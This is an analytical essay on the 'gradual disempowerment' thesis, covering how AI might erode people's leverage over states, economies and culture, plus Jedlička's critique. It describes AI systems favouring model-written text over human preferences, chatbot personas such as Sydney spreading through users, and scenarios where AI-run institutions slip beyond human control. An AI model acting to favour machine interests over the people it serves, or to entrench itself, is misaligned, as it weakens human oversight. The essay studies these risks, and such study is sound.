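Kulveit and colleagues name three things that governments get from their citizens. Citizens pay taxes, which gives a government a reason to want them educated and productive. They serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. They also staff government offices and courts, where they apply the rules with some discretion. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to put down demonstrations mutinied and joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Machine soldiers would not have family ties to demonstrators that might lead them to refuse such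 orders.

The historical argument relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war built the states of Europe. Rulers needed money and soldiers, and where they had to bargain for them, they made concessions, including representative assemblies. But Tilly also described states that relied far more on force. Russia's rulers needed peasants to farm and fight as much as English kings needed merchants to lend, but they forced the peasants into serfdom.

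A government's need for people therefore gives them leverage only if they can withhold what it needs. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who could not leave or strike openly, yet the planters treated them brutally. After the Black Death made workers scarce all over Europe, wages rose in much of the west, but lords in much of the east later tied peasants more tightly to the land. These cases show that being needed is not enough to protect people, but not whether people could be safe without being needed.

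Schools are another mixed case. Kulveit and colleagues treat public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars and other internal conflict to teach children to obey. In Chile, for instance, the government expanded schooling most in provinces that had rebelled in 1859. Her earlier work found that most of the growth in primary schooling came before democracy.

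Rulers did invest in schooling because they depended on their people, as the argument requires. But they did so to shape people's wishes rather than to satisfy them, so this is weak evidence that dependence makes a state serve its citizens. Pupils still learned to read, and some later read things their rulers would have preferred they didn't. A government with machine police might see no need to build schools at all.

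### States that live on oil

Rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, are the closest thing to governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments become more independent of their citizens. People who pay no tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

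The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for growing reliance on oil to make them less democratic.

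Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the money reaches the government without passing through its citizens. The effect of AI would then depend partly on whether the state collected the profits or AI companies kept them. The dispute remains open, and even Ross's result is an average with clear exceptions.

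Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund, has a guideline limiting how much of the fund the government spends each year, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive large oil revenues, but its government has always needed Norwegians as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers.

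Other oil states also need people, though not always their own citizens. The Gulf monarchies employ millions of foreign workers who have few political rights. Citizens of Qatar have a high standard of living and generous public services but little say in who governs them, so they are relatively disempowered.

An AI-run state could need its people less than any of these. Oil revenue pays for police officers but doesn't replace them, whereas AI could supply the revenue and also do the policing, surveillance and paperwork. But AI companies need chip factories, power stations and, so far, many skilled people, and the people they rely on could make demands.

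### Whether past systems served most people

The argument starts from the claim that economies and states have broadly served people. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, defends this in its profile of the problem by pointing out that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Evidence from the last two centuries supports the claim well, with worldwide life expectancy rising from around 30 in 1800 to over 70 now.

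Rulers had needed peasants for thousands of years before 1800, yet the peasants' living standards hardly improved. Dependence on people therefore can't by itself explain why their lives later got so much better. Science, unions and the vote are obvious alternative explanations. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that industry needed more from people than farming did. It is much harder to force an engineer to have a good idea than to force someone to dig a ditch.

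A weaker claim is that states' dependence on people prevents the worst treatment of them. "Gradual Disempowerment" accepts that past societies did abhorrent things, and argues that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. This is more plausible, but the protection seems very weak. The Soviet government exported grain during the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed millions, and lasted almost six more decades. A state's need for enough living workers can still leave very many people unprotected.

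Evidence also suggests that voting influences policy less than one might hope. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared opinion surveys with policy outcomes on almost 1,800 questions and concluded that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Ordinary Americans often got what they wanted anyway, because the rich wanted the same thing. Some of that agreement may exist because employers need healthy workers and passable roads. If AI removed those needs, the interests of rich and poor could diverge, and the poor would have only their votes with which to influence policy.

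The argument can hold even if past systems treated most people badly. It requires only that they would have treated people worse if they had not needed them.

### How much work AI would have to replace

The premises differ in what supports them and in how far automation would have to go.

| Premise | Main support | Work AI must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Economies and states have broadly served people | Evidence, strong only for the last two centuries | None |
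| They did so partly because they needed people | Historical cases that point both ways | None |
| Labour's share of income falls towards zero | Economic models | All essential work |
| Owners lose control too | Analogy with landed aristocrats | Most management |
| States that don't need citizens' taxes neglect citizens | Disputed data on oil states, extended by analogy | Most taxed work |
| Rulers no longer fear that their forces will refuse orders | Past mutinies, extended by analogy | A small but decisive part |

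People could lose their bargaining power long before they lose their wages. Suppose machines run half the cranes in a port. The dockers still do half the work and may still be well paid, but if they strike, the machines can keep food and medicine moving for months while the dockers' savings run out. Likewise, a ruler may need only enough machines to hold the capital, the armouries and the data centres against the rest of the army, rather than enough to replace every soldier.

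## Culture that machines make, spread and choose

Culture has depended on people even more than economies and armies have. A port can run with half its dockers, but a song is soon forgotten if nobody plays or sings it. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They argue that this dependence on people has limited how much culture could harm them, and that the limit will weaken as AI systems start to make, spread and choose culture too.

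### Cultural variants and their human hosts

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson set out the theory behind the argument in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). A cultural variant is an idea, practice, style or value that others can copy, and variants compete for people's limited attention and memory. A bread recipe spreads if people like the bread, while a chain letter spreads because people fear the bad luck it threatens if they don't pass it on. Butler saw this kind of selection among tobacco pipes before Boyd and Richerson applied it to ideas.

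The recipe and the chain letter both need people to carry them, so a variant that ruins the people who carry it tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, could gain members only through conversion and adoption. They numbered several thousand in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century, and only a handful remain. A harmful practice can also weaken a whole community until its neighbours conquer it or its members leave.

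The limit is loose. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, yet it spread around the world because smokers usually have decades to pass on the habit before it kills them. Competition between communities is also slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinctions in New Guinea to estimate that such competition would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a practice that helps a community survive.

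The economist Robin Hanson argues that this protection was already failing before AI, a problem he calls cultural drift. Trade and mass media have merged thousands of small cultures into a few large ones, which are rich, mostly at peace and unlikely to collapse. Their values also change faster than the values of peasants did, so harmful changes accumulate, and hardly any community fails because of them. His main example is falling birth rates.

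*How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) rejects the comparison between cultural and biological evolution because people invent things on purpose rather than at random. But inventions still spread only if people adopt them, as they did Butler's machines, and *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) adds that Darwin treated the deliberate breeding of animals as a special case of natural selection. This is enough for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that some variants are copied more than others for reasons other than human welfare. However, people can also respond deliberately to these changes, so a theory of selection alone will predict their future badly.

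### What changes when machines copy culture too

A printing press makes copies, but people decide what to print and what to read. An AI system can write an essay, recommend it to readers, summarise it and choose it over others. Levin Brinkmann and others introduced the term "machine culture" for this in 2023. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises their idea as the claim that machines now generate, transmit and select cultural variants.

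Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if AI systems also copy cultural variants, a variant can succeed because AI can easily process it or pass it on, or because it is useful to AI systems. It doesn't have to benefit people, appeal to them or even leave them alive. An ideology hostile to people, for example, would no longer need enough living followers to keep it going.

Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger, which would exist even if human taste still decided what spread. Suppose a newspaper tests ten headlines a week on its readers and an AI system tests a thousand an hour. Readers' clicks decide the winner in both cases, but the AI system will find the most irresistible headline much sooner. People also need time to learn to distrust new tricks, as they did with emails from foreign princes. The paper calls such learned resistance "cultural antibodies".

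*Technohybridism* also reports a less alarming description from Henry Farrell and others, who compare large AI models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which organise and pass on what people know. On this view, a language model is a new channel for human culture and, like a library, not a host for it. The two descriptions differ in practice only if AI systems favour cultural variants that people would not have favoured.

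### An invented example with two variants

Suppose two styles of recipe compete, with invented rates of copying. Style A begins with a story about the cook's grandmother, and style B consists of short numbered steps under many headings. When people do the copying, every 100 recipes in style A lead to 120 in the next round, and every 100 in style B lead to 100. When machines do the copying, the figures are 100 for style A and 150 for style B. Which style spreads faster depends on how much of the copying machines do.

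| Machines' share of copying | Growth of A per round | Growth of B per round | Which style gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.20 | × 1.00 | A |
| 20% | × 1.16 | × 1.10 | A |
| About 29% | × 1.14 | × 1.14 | Neither |
| 50% | × 1.10 | × 1.25 | B |
| 100% | × 1.00 | × 1.50 | B |

Style B gains on style A once machines do more than about 29% of the copying, even though people still prefer A. At 50%, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 1.25 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.136, each round. If B starts with 1% of all recipes, it reaches half after about 36 rounds. At 30%, just above the threshold, the same rise takes more than 500 rounds.

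In the example, selection doesn't depend on speed. Thirty-six rounds take three years if each lasts a month, and about five weeks if each lasts a day. Shorter rounds don't change the 29% threshold, so if people did all the copying, A would still win, only sooner.

To represent the protection that human hosts provide, suppose a third style, C, contains dangerous advice about canning. People make only 70 new copies from every 100, but machines copy C as readily as B. If only people copy it, C dies out. Once machines do more than 37.5% of the copying, the number of copies grows. C still grows more slowly than A until machines do half of the copying, so a harmful variant could survive for a long time without becoming dominant.

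The model assumes that people copy passively, a fault that *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) finds in selection models generally. A real cook might keep the grandmother in a recipe and add numbered steps. The model also keeps the rates fixed, whereas developers train AI on human ratings and can correct a taste that people dislike. As *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes, human preferences shape how machines behave. Those preferences can also change in response, if people who read mostly numbered steps come to like them. Finally, the model measures success only by the number of copies, so a million recipes that nobody opens would count as a great success.

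### Making, steering and being the audience

"Losing culture to machines" can mean that people make less of it, steer it less, or are no longer its audience. A film producer who never touches a camera steers a film without making it. A freelance writer who writes on whatever topics a website's software assigns makes plenty of culture but steers very little of it. People could still be the audience for films that no person made or steered, and might love them.

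In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would make a smaller share of culture and steer it less, though most works would still be aimed at them. They don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would find it harder to hold back addictive content and harmful ideologies. In absolute disempowerment, culture would change too fast for people to understand or would mainly serve AI systems. People might also become a resource in cultural battles they couldn't follow.

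### How much of the web and of music machines make

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the public web contains text that AI wrote or edited. The researchers ran 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 through AI-writing detectors. They corrected the results for the detectors' error rates, which they estimated partly from pages older than ChatGPT. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

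AI text was least common, at 11.6%, on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's pages. Its share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers. People who mostly visit well-known sites will therefore see less AI text than the average suggests. The average also counts pages that people wrote themselves and had a chatbot correct for grammar. The share of AI text could also have risen without people writing any less, if AI pages were added to what people would have written anyway.

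AI-generated music can make up a large share of new uploads but a small share of listening. Deezer, a French streaming service, received about 18,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025, according to Simpson, in *Daily deliveries keep increasing*. The number had risen to 60,000 by January 2026, or 39% of new uploads, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). By June it was nearly 90,000, and on peak days AI tracks made up more than half of all new music. But they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

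Deezer says that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which typically means that bots played them to collect royalties. If that rate still held in 2026, genuine plays of AI music made up less than 0.5% of all streams. That share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, more than 42 million of them according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has an interest in making the number of AI tracks look large and its own defences look effective.

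The web and music figures are good evidence that machines make a growing share of what people publish. They are much weaker evidence of who steers culture, because people chose to put most of those pages and tracks online, for purposes such as advertising a salon or defrauding a streaming service.

### What language models choose

People hand over control of culture more directly when they let AI choose for them. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models choose differently from people. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, co-wrote it. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. Models then saw pairs of descriptions, one by a human and one by a model, in both orders, and chose which of the two products, papers or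 films to recommend. Human assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description. The results for descriptions by GPT-4 were as follows.

| Item | Models chose the GPT-4 version | People chose the GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Most people also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so the models may have preferred it partly because it was better written. The product result is more worrying, because people and models preferred opposite versions, as they do with the two recipe styles. However, the comparison used only 13 human assistants, six for each kind of item. With text from GPT-3.5, people chose the machine's film summaries about as often as the models did. The models are also old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

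Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may have been responding to something other than AI authorship. This objection matters more for claims of discrimination against human authors than for cultural selection, since a style can spread because machines favour it even if they can't tell who wrote the text.

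Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked whether each model favoured its own prose over that of other models. He rebuilt the original results from 21,828 valid choices and found an advantage of only about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions. If each model had preferred only its own style, rival models might have preserved several styles, but a shared taste favours the same style everywhere. A seller who wants to please AI shopping assistants has a reason to let a model write the advertisement, even if human customers like it less.

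### Sameness in what models write

A shared taste matters more when there is little variety to choose from, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models offer little. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

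Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will resemble each other, so a score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 that unrelated answers score. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between a fifth and a third scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

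The most famous example is also ambiguous. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. The answers are repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with volunteers recruited online but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

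They also found that when a model was told to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Few users will bother to phrase a request this way, so the model's default matters a great deal. A handful of companies choose these defaults for hundreds of millions of people, and for now those companies may have gained more power over culture than the machines have.

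### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Unscripted speech is better evidence that chatbots influence people than writing, which people may have pasted from a chatbot. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 737,083 hours of unscripted speech from podcasts. They listed words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". For each word, they combined other words with a similar history of use to predict how often people would have said it without ChatGPT.

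In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its predicted frequency in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. In an experiment from the same study, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that said, for example, "mug" rather than "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures on their own. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People also pick up words from human partners, so the experiment shows that they can pick up words from chatbots too, but not that chatbots are unusually influential.

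"Delve" then became less common. By the end of the data, its use in a general sample of podcasts was 35% below the prediction, though that estimate is rough. Newer models use the word less, which could explain a return to normal but not a fall below it. More likely, people had learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing and avoided it. Use of "boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less mockery, stayed high. This looks like a small example of cultural antibodies, but the reaction took more than a year for one conspicuous word. A model's slight preference for one side of a political question would be harder to notice.

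### Agents and personas that spread among machines

People would stop being the audience for culture if AI systems mostly made it for one another. Researchers have shown on a small scale that ideas can spread among AI agents. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and others built a simulated town with 25 agents and gave one of them the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 12 others had heard about it and five turned up. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and others had groups of agents play a game in which pairs scored if both players chose the same letter as a name. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, but whole groups settled on one letter. The groups also leaned towards certain letters even when an agent tested alone had shown no preference.

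The second experiment matters more for machine culture, because the group had a tendency that nobody could have found by testing its members separately. But the agents were agreeing on letters of the alphabet, and the researchers had set up the game and its rewards.

Networks outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and people were supposed only to watch. Its agents debated whether they were conscious and founded a religion about lobsters. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing prevented people from posting too. Many of the most widely shared posts spread because people found them funny or frightening and shared them elsewhere.

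People and machines both help spread AI personas. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so the character entered the text that later models learned from. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a different company's model, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They see Sydney as an early cultural variant that succeeded because machines could easily reproduce it.

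This is only partly convincing, because a language model can also imitate Sherlock Holmes after a few lines of prompting. Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, which is ordinary human selection. It was new in that no author designed it and it could reappear in models whose makers had never wanted it.

Users took a more active part in a later case. In 2025 the writer Adele Lopez collected posts by people whose chatbots, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas that spoke of spirals and awakening. Some users published prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Her collection shows that this happened but not how often. A persona that persuades its user to post such a prompt spreads much like a chain letter, and still depends on people to pass it on. Users' attachment can also keep a model in service. When OpenAI replaced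 GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

AI songs played by bots on Deezer are perhaps the clearest existing example of culture without a human audience, though a person still collects the money. There is no current evidence of a large body of culture that AI systems make for one another and that benefits no person.

### Go, chess and the demand for human work

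The board game Go suggests that machine culture can enrich human culture. In 2016 AlphaGo, an AI program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Minkyu Shin and others (2023) later had another program judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Play improved after AI surpassed people. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be good.

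However, even a move that is new to history can become one that everyone plays. Go professionals used to teach that invading a corner early was a mistake, but many adopted the move after AI programs played it. Sukwoong Choi and others found that players improved most in the early part of the game, which they can study with an AI program beforehand. The players learned a great deal, but much of it came from the same few AI programs.

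*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) helps to explain why Go turned out well. In an experiment and a simulation, people adopted strategies that machines had discovered and passed them on if the strategies were easy enough to learn and clearly worked better. Go meets both conditions, because players can study the moves and every game has a winner. People could also adopt a moral view or a style of argument from an AI, but without any comparable test of whether it was an improvement.

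Computers have been stronger than people at chess for decades, but spectators mostly watch human players. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, while games between computers attract a tiny audience by comparison. Spectators seem to care about nerves, rivalry and the possibility of a blunder. Chess engines have still changed how people watch, because most broadcasts show a bar with the computer's estimate of who is winning. People play and enjoy the games, but the engine's evaluation determines which moves count as good.

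Many people want human work outside sport too. Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 80% of them wanted labels on AI music. Of those who used streaming services, 60% wanted to keep fully AI-generated tracks out of the main charts (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). But 61% said they would listen to such music at least once out of curiosity. People can act on a preference for human work only if they can recognise it, and in an earlier Deezer survey, 97% of listeners could not tell AI songs from human ones (VICE, *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*).

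Deezer's records show the same difficulty. In the new survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. They may not have known it was AI-generated when they chose it, though one track in a large library matters little. Chess organisers can search players and ban computers from the hall, but musicians and writers would have to rely on labels and detection programs, which would need to keep working as AI improved.

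### Flourishing and marginal at once

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America. They write that these peoples' cultures are in some ways livelier than ever, since artists have modern tools, communities can share their knowledge online, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures have little influence on the states around them. Human culture as a whole might end up in the same position, with more novels and better concerts than today but very little effect on how civilisation develops.

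The comparison does show that a culture can flourish while marginal. It also shows that marginality matters even to people making good art, because others may decide what happens to their rivers, schools and burial grounds.

In Canada's 2021 census, about 237,000 Indigenous people, roughly one in eight, said they could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. That was 4% fewer than in 2016, so "livelier than ever" is too generous a description of Indigenous culture there. A people can produce more art than their grandparents did while losing the language their grandparents told stories in. Counting creative works would therefore be a poor way to check whether human culture was doing well in an age of AI.

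The causes also differ, because Indigenous cultures became marginal through force rather than through a gradual preference for something more convenient. Settlers and governments took Indigenous peoples' land, broke treaties, and sent their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Much of today's revival came from people who fought those policies. The case is therefore weak evidence that small voluntary steps would make human culture marginal. Humanity would also start from a much stronger position, since people still own the machines and wrote most of what the models learned from.

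The comparison may be too hopeful in another respect. Indigenous peoples have won back some of their influence because the institutions that marginalised them consist of people, who can change their minds or follow their own laws. In 2020 the United States Supreme Court ruled that much of eastern Oklahoma is still a reservation for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never dissolved it. A judge can read a nineteenth-century treaty, recognise a promise in it and think that her country ought to keep it. If AI systems ran the dominant culture, people would need those systems, or whoever controlled them, to care about such promises too.

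## Whether societies would notice and resist

People might notice what is happening and coordinate to stop it early, while voters, workers and judges still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues say people would "not necessarily" do so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them.

### Competition, prosperity and shifted burdens

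Hammer Co. had to buy the machines because its rival did, and Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure between states. CBS News gives the example of a war in which one army lets AI make battlefield decisions, so the other has to do the same or it will react too slowly. Rulers may also like AI officials because such officials would take no bribes and build no following of their own.

People might also not notice that they are losing influence if they are prospering. The economy could grow, crime could fall and elections could take place on schedule. Anyone who objected would have to weigh an unmeasured loss against visible benefits.

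The state, the economy and culture can keep one another in check, as when a government fines a polluter or a newspaper exposes a minister. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can also use these connections to do harm. For decades, tobacco companies spent their profits on influencing both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking.

Using one system to protect another can also shift the burden to the first. For example, people who have lost their wages may come to depend on state payments just as their influence over the state weakens. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state might help, but it would make the state more vulnerable to anything that manipulated the voters.

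### Policy myopia

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments will focus on the wrong problems because of policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises before slow, structural dangers. Sahoo expects highly capable AI systems to make this habit much worse by promoting whatever holds people's attention.

Suppose a river authority employs a hydrologist to work out where the town will need dykes in thirty years. Every winter she has to drop this and organise pumps because of dramatic footage of flooded cellars, and eventually she leaves for a job where she can finish her work. The authority then buys an AI system to plan the dykes. The system weighs farmland against houses as the council preferred in 2026. Twenty years later the residents care more about the farmland, but nobody at the authority knows how to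 change the plan or even check it.

Sahoo simulated this kind of decline. Without safeguards, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delayed this to between 25 and 35 years. Sahoo chose the equations and did not fit them to the record of any real institution, so the results illustrate his argument but do not test it.

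He also overstates his case when he calls myopia the primary mechanism of disempowerment. The head of Hammer Co. paid close attention throughout and lost control anyway. Governments can also protect long-term work from the news cycle, as many do by making central banks independent. Still, if he is right about myopia, people should react strongly when an AI does something shocking and weakly when it gradually takes over their work, and observers can check whether they do.

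### One loop, step by step

Imagine a government that raises 100 units of tax a year, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from companies.

1. Firms replace staff with AI because their rivals do. Wages shrink, and more of the economy's income goes to a few AI companies.
2. The government now raises 30 units from people and 70 from companies. It spends 50 on a monthly payment to every household.
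3. The three largest AI companies pay 40 of those 70 units. They ask for looser rules on where AI may work without human supervision, and mention that they could move abroad.
4. The 40 units would cover four-fifths of the household payments. Legislators know this, and so do voters, many of whom would rather keep the payment than the rules.
5. The legislature loosens the rules and firms replace more staff. The next round starts with more people living on the payment.

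The household payment may be a good policy, and the voters in step 4 are making a sensible choice in a bad position. But those voters used to supply 80% of the government's income and now supply 30%, so a strike or a tax revolt would put much less pressure on the government.

The loop could break in several places. Data centres are hard to move, for example, and countries can agree not to undercut one another. In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, although the United States later won an exemption for its own companies.

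A loop can also reinforce itself without running out of control. Suppose firms replace 1% of a country's jobs with AI, and the political influence they gain leads to another 0.5% being replaced, then 0.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 2%. If each round is instead nine-tenths the size of the last, the total approaches 10%. The process would replace every job only if each round were more than 99% the size of the last.

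Opposition can determine whether job losses to AI keep growing or level off. Suppose the first round of automation replaces 1% of jobs, and each later round would be 1.1 times the size of the last if nobody objected. If strikes and new laws reduce that ratio to 0.8, the total levels off at 5% of jobs. Jedlička's main complaint is that the gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out such strikes and laws.

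### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, examines Kulveit's scenario and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička says both scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse.

Jedlička sees this as technological determinism. In its strong form, this is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology is the stronger force. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people can choose to go through or not.

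He describes several ways people could change the course of AI. One is by acting on what they believe about it, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If workers blame AI for a wave of redundancies, they may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause.

People also organise to resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI, and a resistance of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. He thinks this resistance could be better organised than earlier ones, because AI also threatens highly skilled professionals.

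Early decisions can be hard to undo, which Jedlička calls lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing a standard distance between the rails. A decision now about who may copy an AI model, or which rules it follows, could likewise affect later models for decades. Countries will also make different decisions. He expects the European Union to cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's government to keep tighter control over how AI spreads.

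His last group of mechanisms is psychological. In one experiment he cites, children grew attached within days to a robot that could not speak, and turned to it for comfort when their mothers were away. But people tend to fight for a freedom they feel they are losing, which psychologists call reactance. A teenager brought up partly by an AI might love it or rebel against it.

Jedlička combines these ideas in what he calls a social singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far or so fast that it transforms the world. In a social singularity, people who expect a technological one respond by changing society abruptly, and the change is powerful enough to redirect AI itself. For example, a forecast that AI will run trials might lead law students to abandon their degrees and lawyers to persuade parliament to ban AI from the courts, years before any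 AI could do the job. The forecast would then be less likely to come true.

### Whether resistance would succeed

Part of Jedlička's critique is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss checks and balances, protest and revolution, and they wrote their paper partly to provoke a response. They expect resistance to fail once AI has weakened strikes and given the state automated police. Jedlička notices this argument but doesn't refute it. He shows that people would probably fight back, but it is harder to say whether they would win.

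Resistance had mixed results in his own historical cases. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, made machine-breaking a capital crime and hanged many of them, and the textile machines stayed. The farm labourers were also harshly punished, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Farmers could do without the machines because labour was cheap and the machines saved them little money. An AI that does the work for a tenth of the price would be harder to keep out.

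Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also speed up disempowerment. Lock-in would make a bad arrangement permanent as easily as a good one. People who love an AI companion may defend the company that makes it, and so may employees who depend on that company. Differences between countries protect people only if the more cautious countries can withstand competition from the others.

Jedlička concedes that the authorities could suppress an uprising and come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before people revolted. He doesn't specify when one mechanism would outweigh another. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but much weaker reasons to think people would end up in control.

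Timing may matter more than either side acknowledges. People can resist most effectively early on, while employers and governments still need them, but they have the strongest reason to resist later, after they have lost their jobs and much of their leverage. Early warnings could lead people to resist sooner, if they believe them.

### When competition leaves a choice

The two accounts may be right on different scales. Examined closely, the history of any technology includes many choices that could have gone differently. Over centuries, however, states that refuse a decisive weapon tend to lose to states that adopt it, and competition removes choices that weaken a society. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and others (2024), who write that "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory".

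Japan's history shows how much a society's ability to resist a technology depends on its rivals. Japan's rulers restricted gun making for more than two centuries, while no foreign power seriously threatened them. Historians disagree about how far guns actually declined, but Japanese weapons certainly fell behind Europe's. After the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, Japan rearmed as fast as it could.

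*Technological change and the international system* finds that, over two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was spread over more states, apparently because their leaders feared attack or coercion. If the pattern holds, adoption should be slower in a world where the United States and China dominate AI, because there are few leading powers. But two hostile powers can still race each other, as the Americans and Soviets did with missiles. The finding is also only about the speed of adoption, and a state could adopt AI quickly while keeping people in charge of it.

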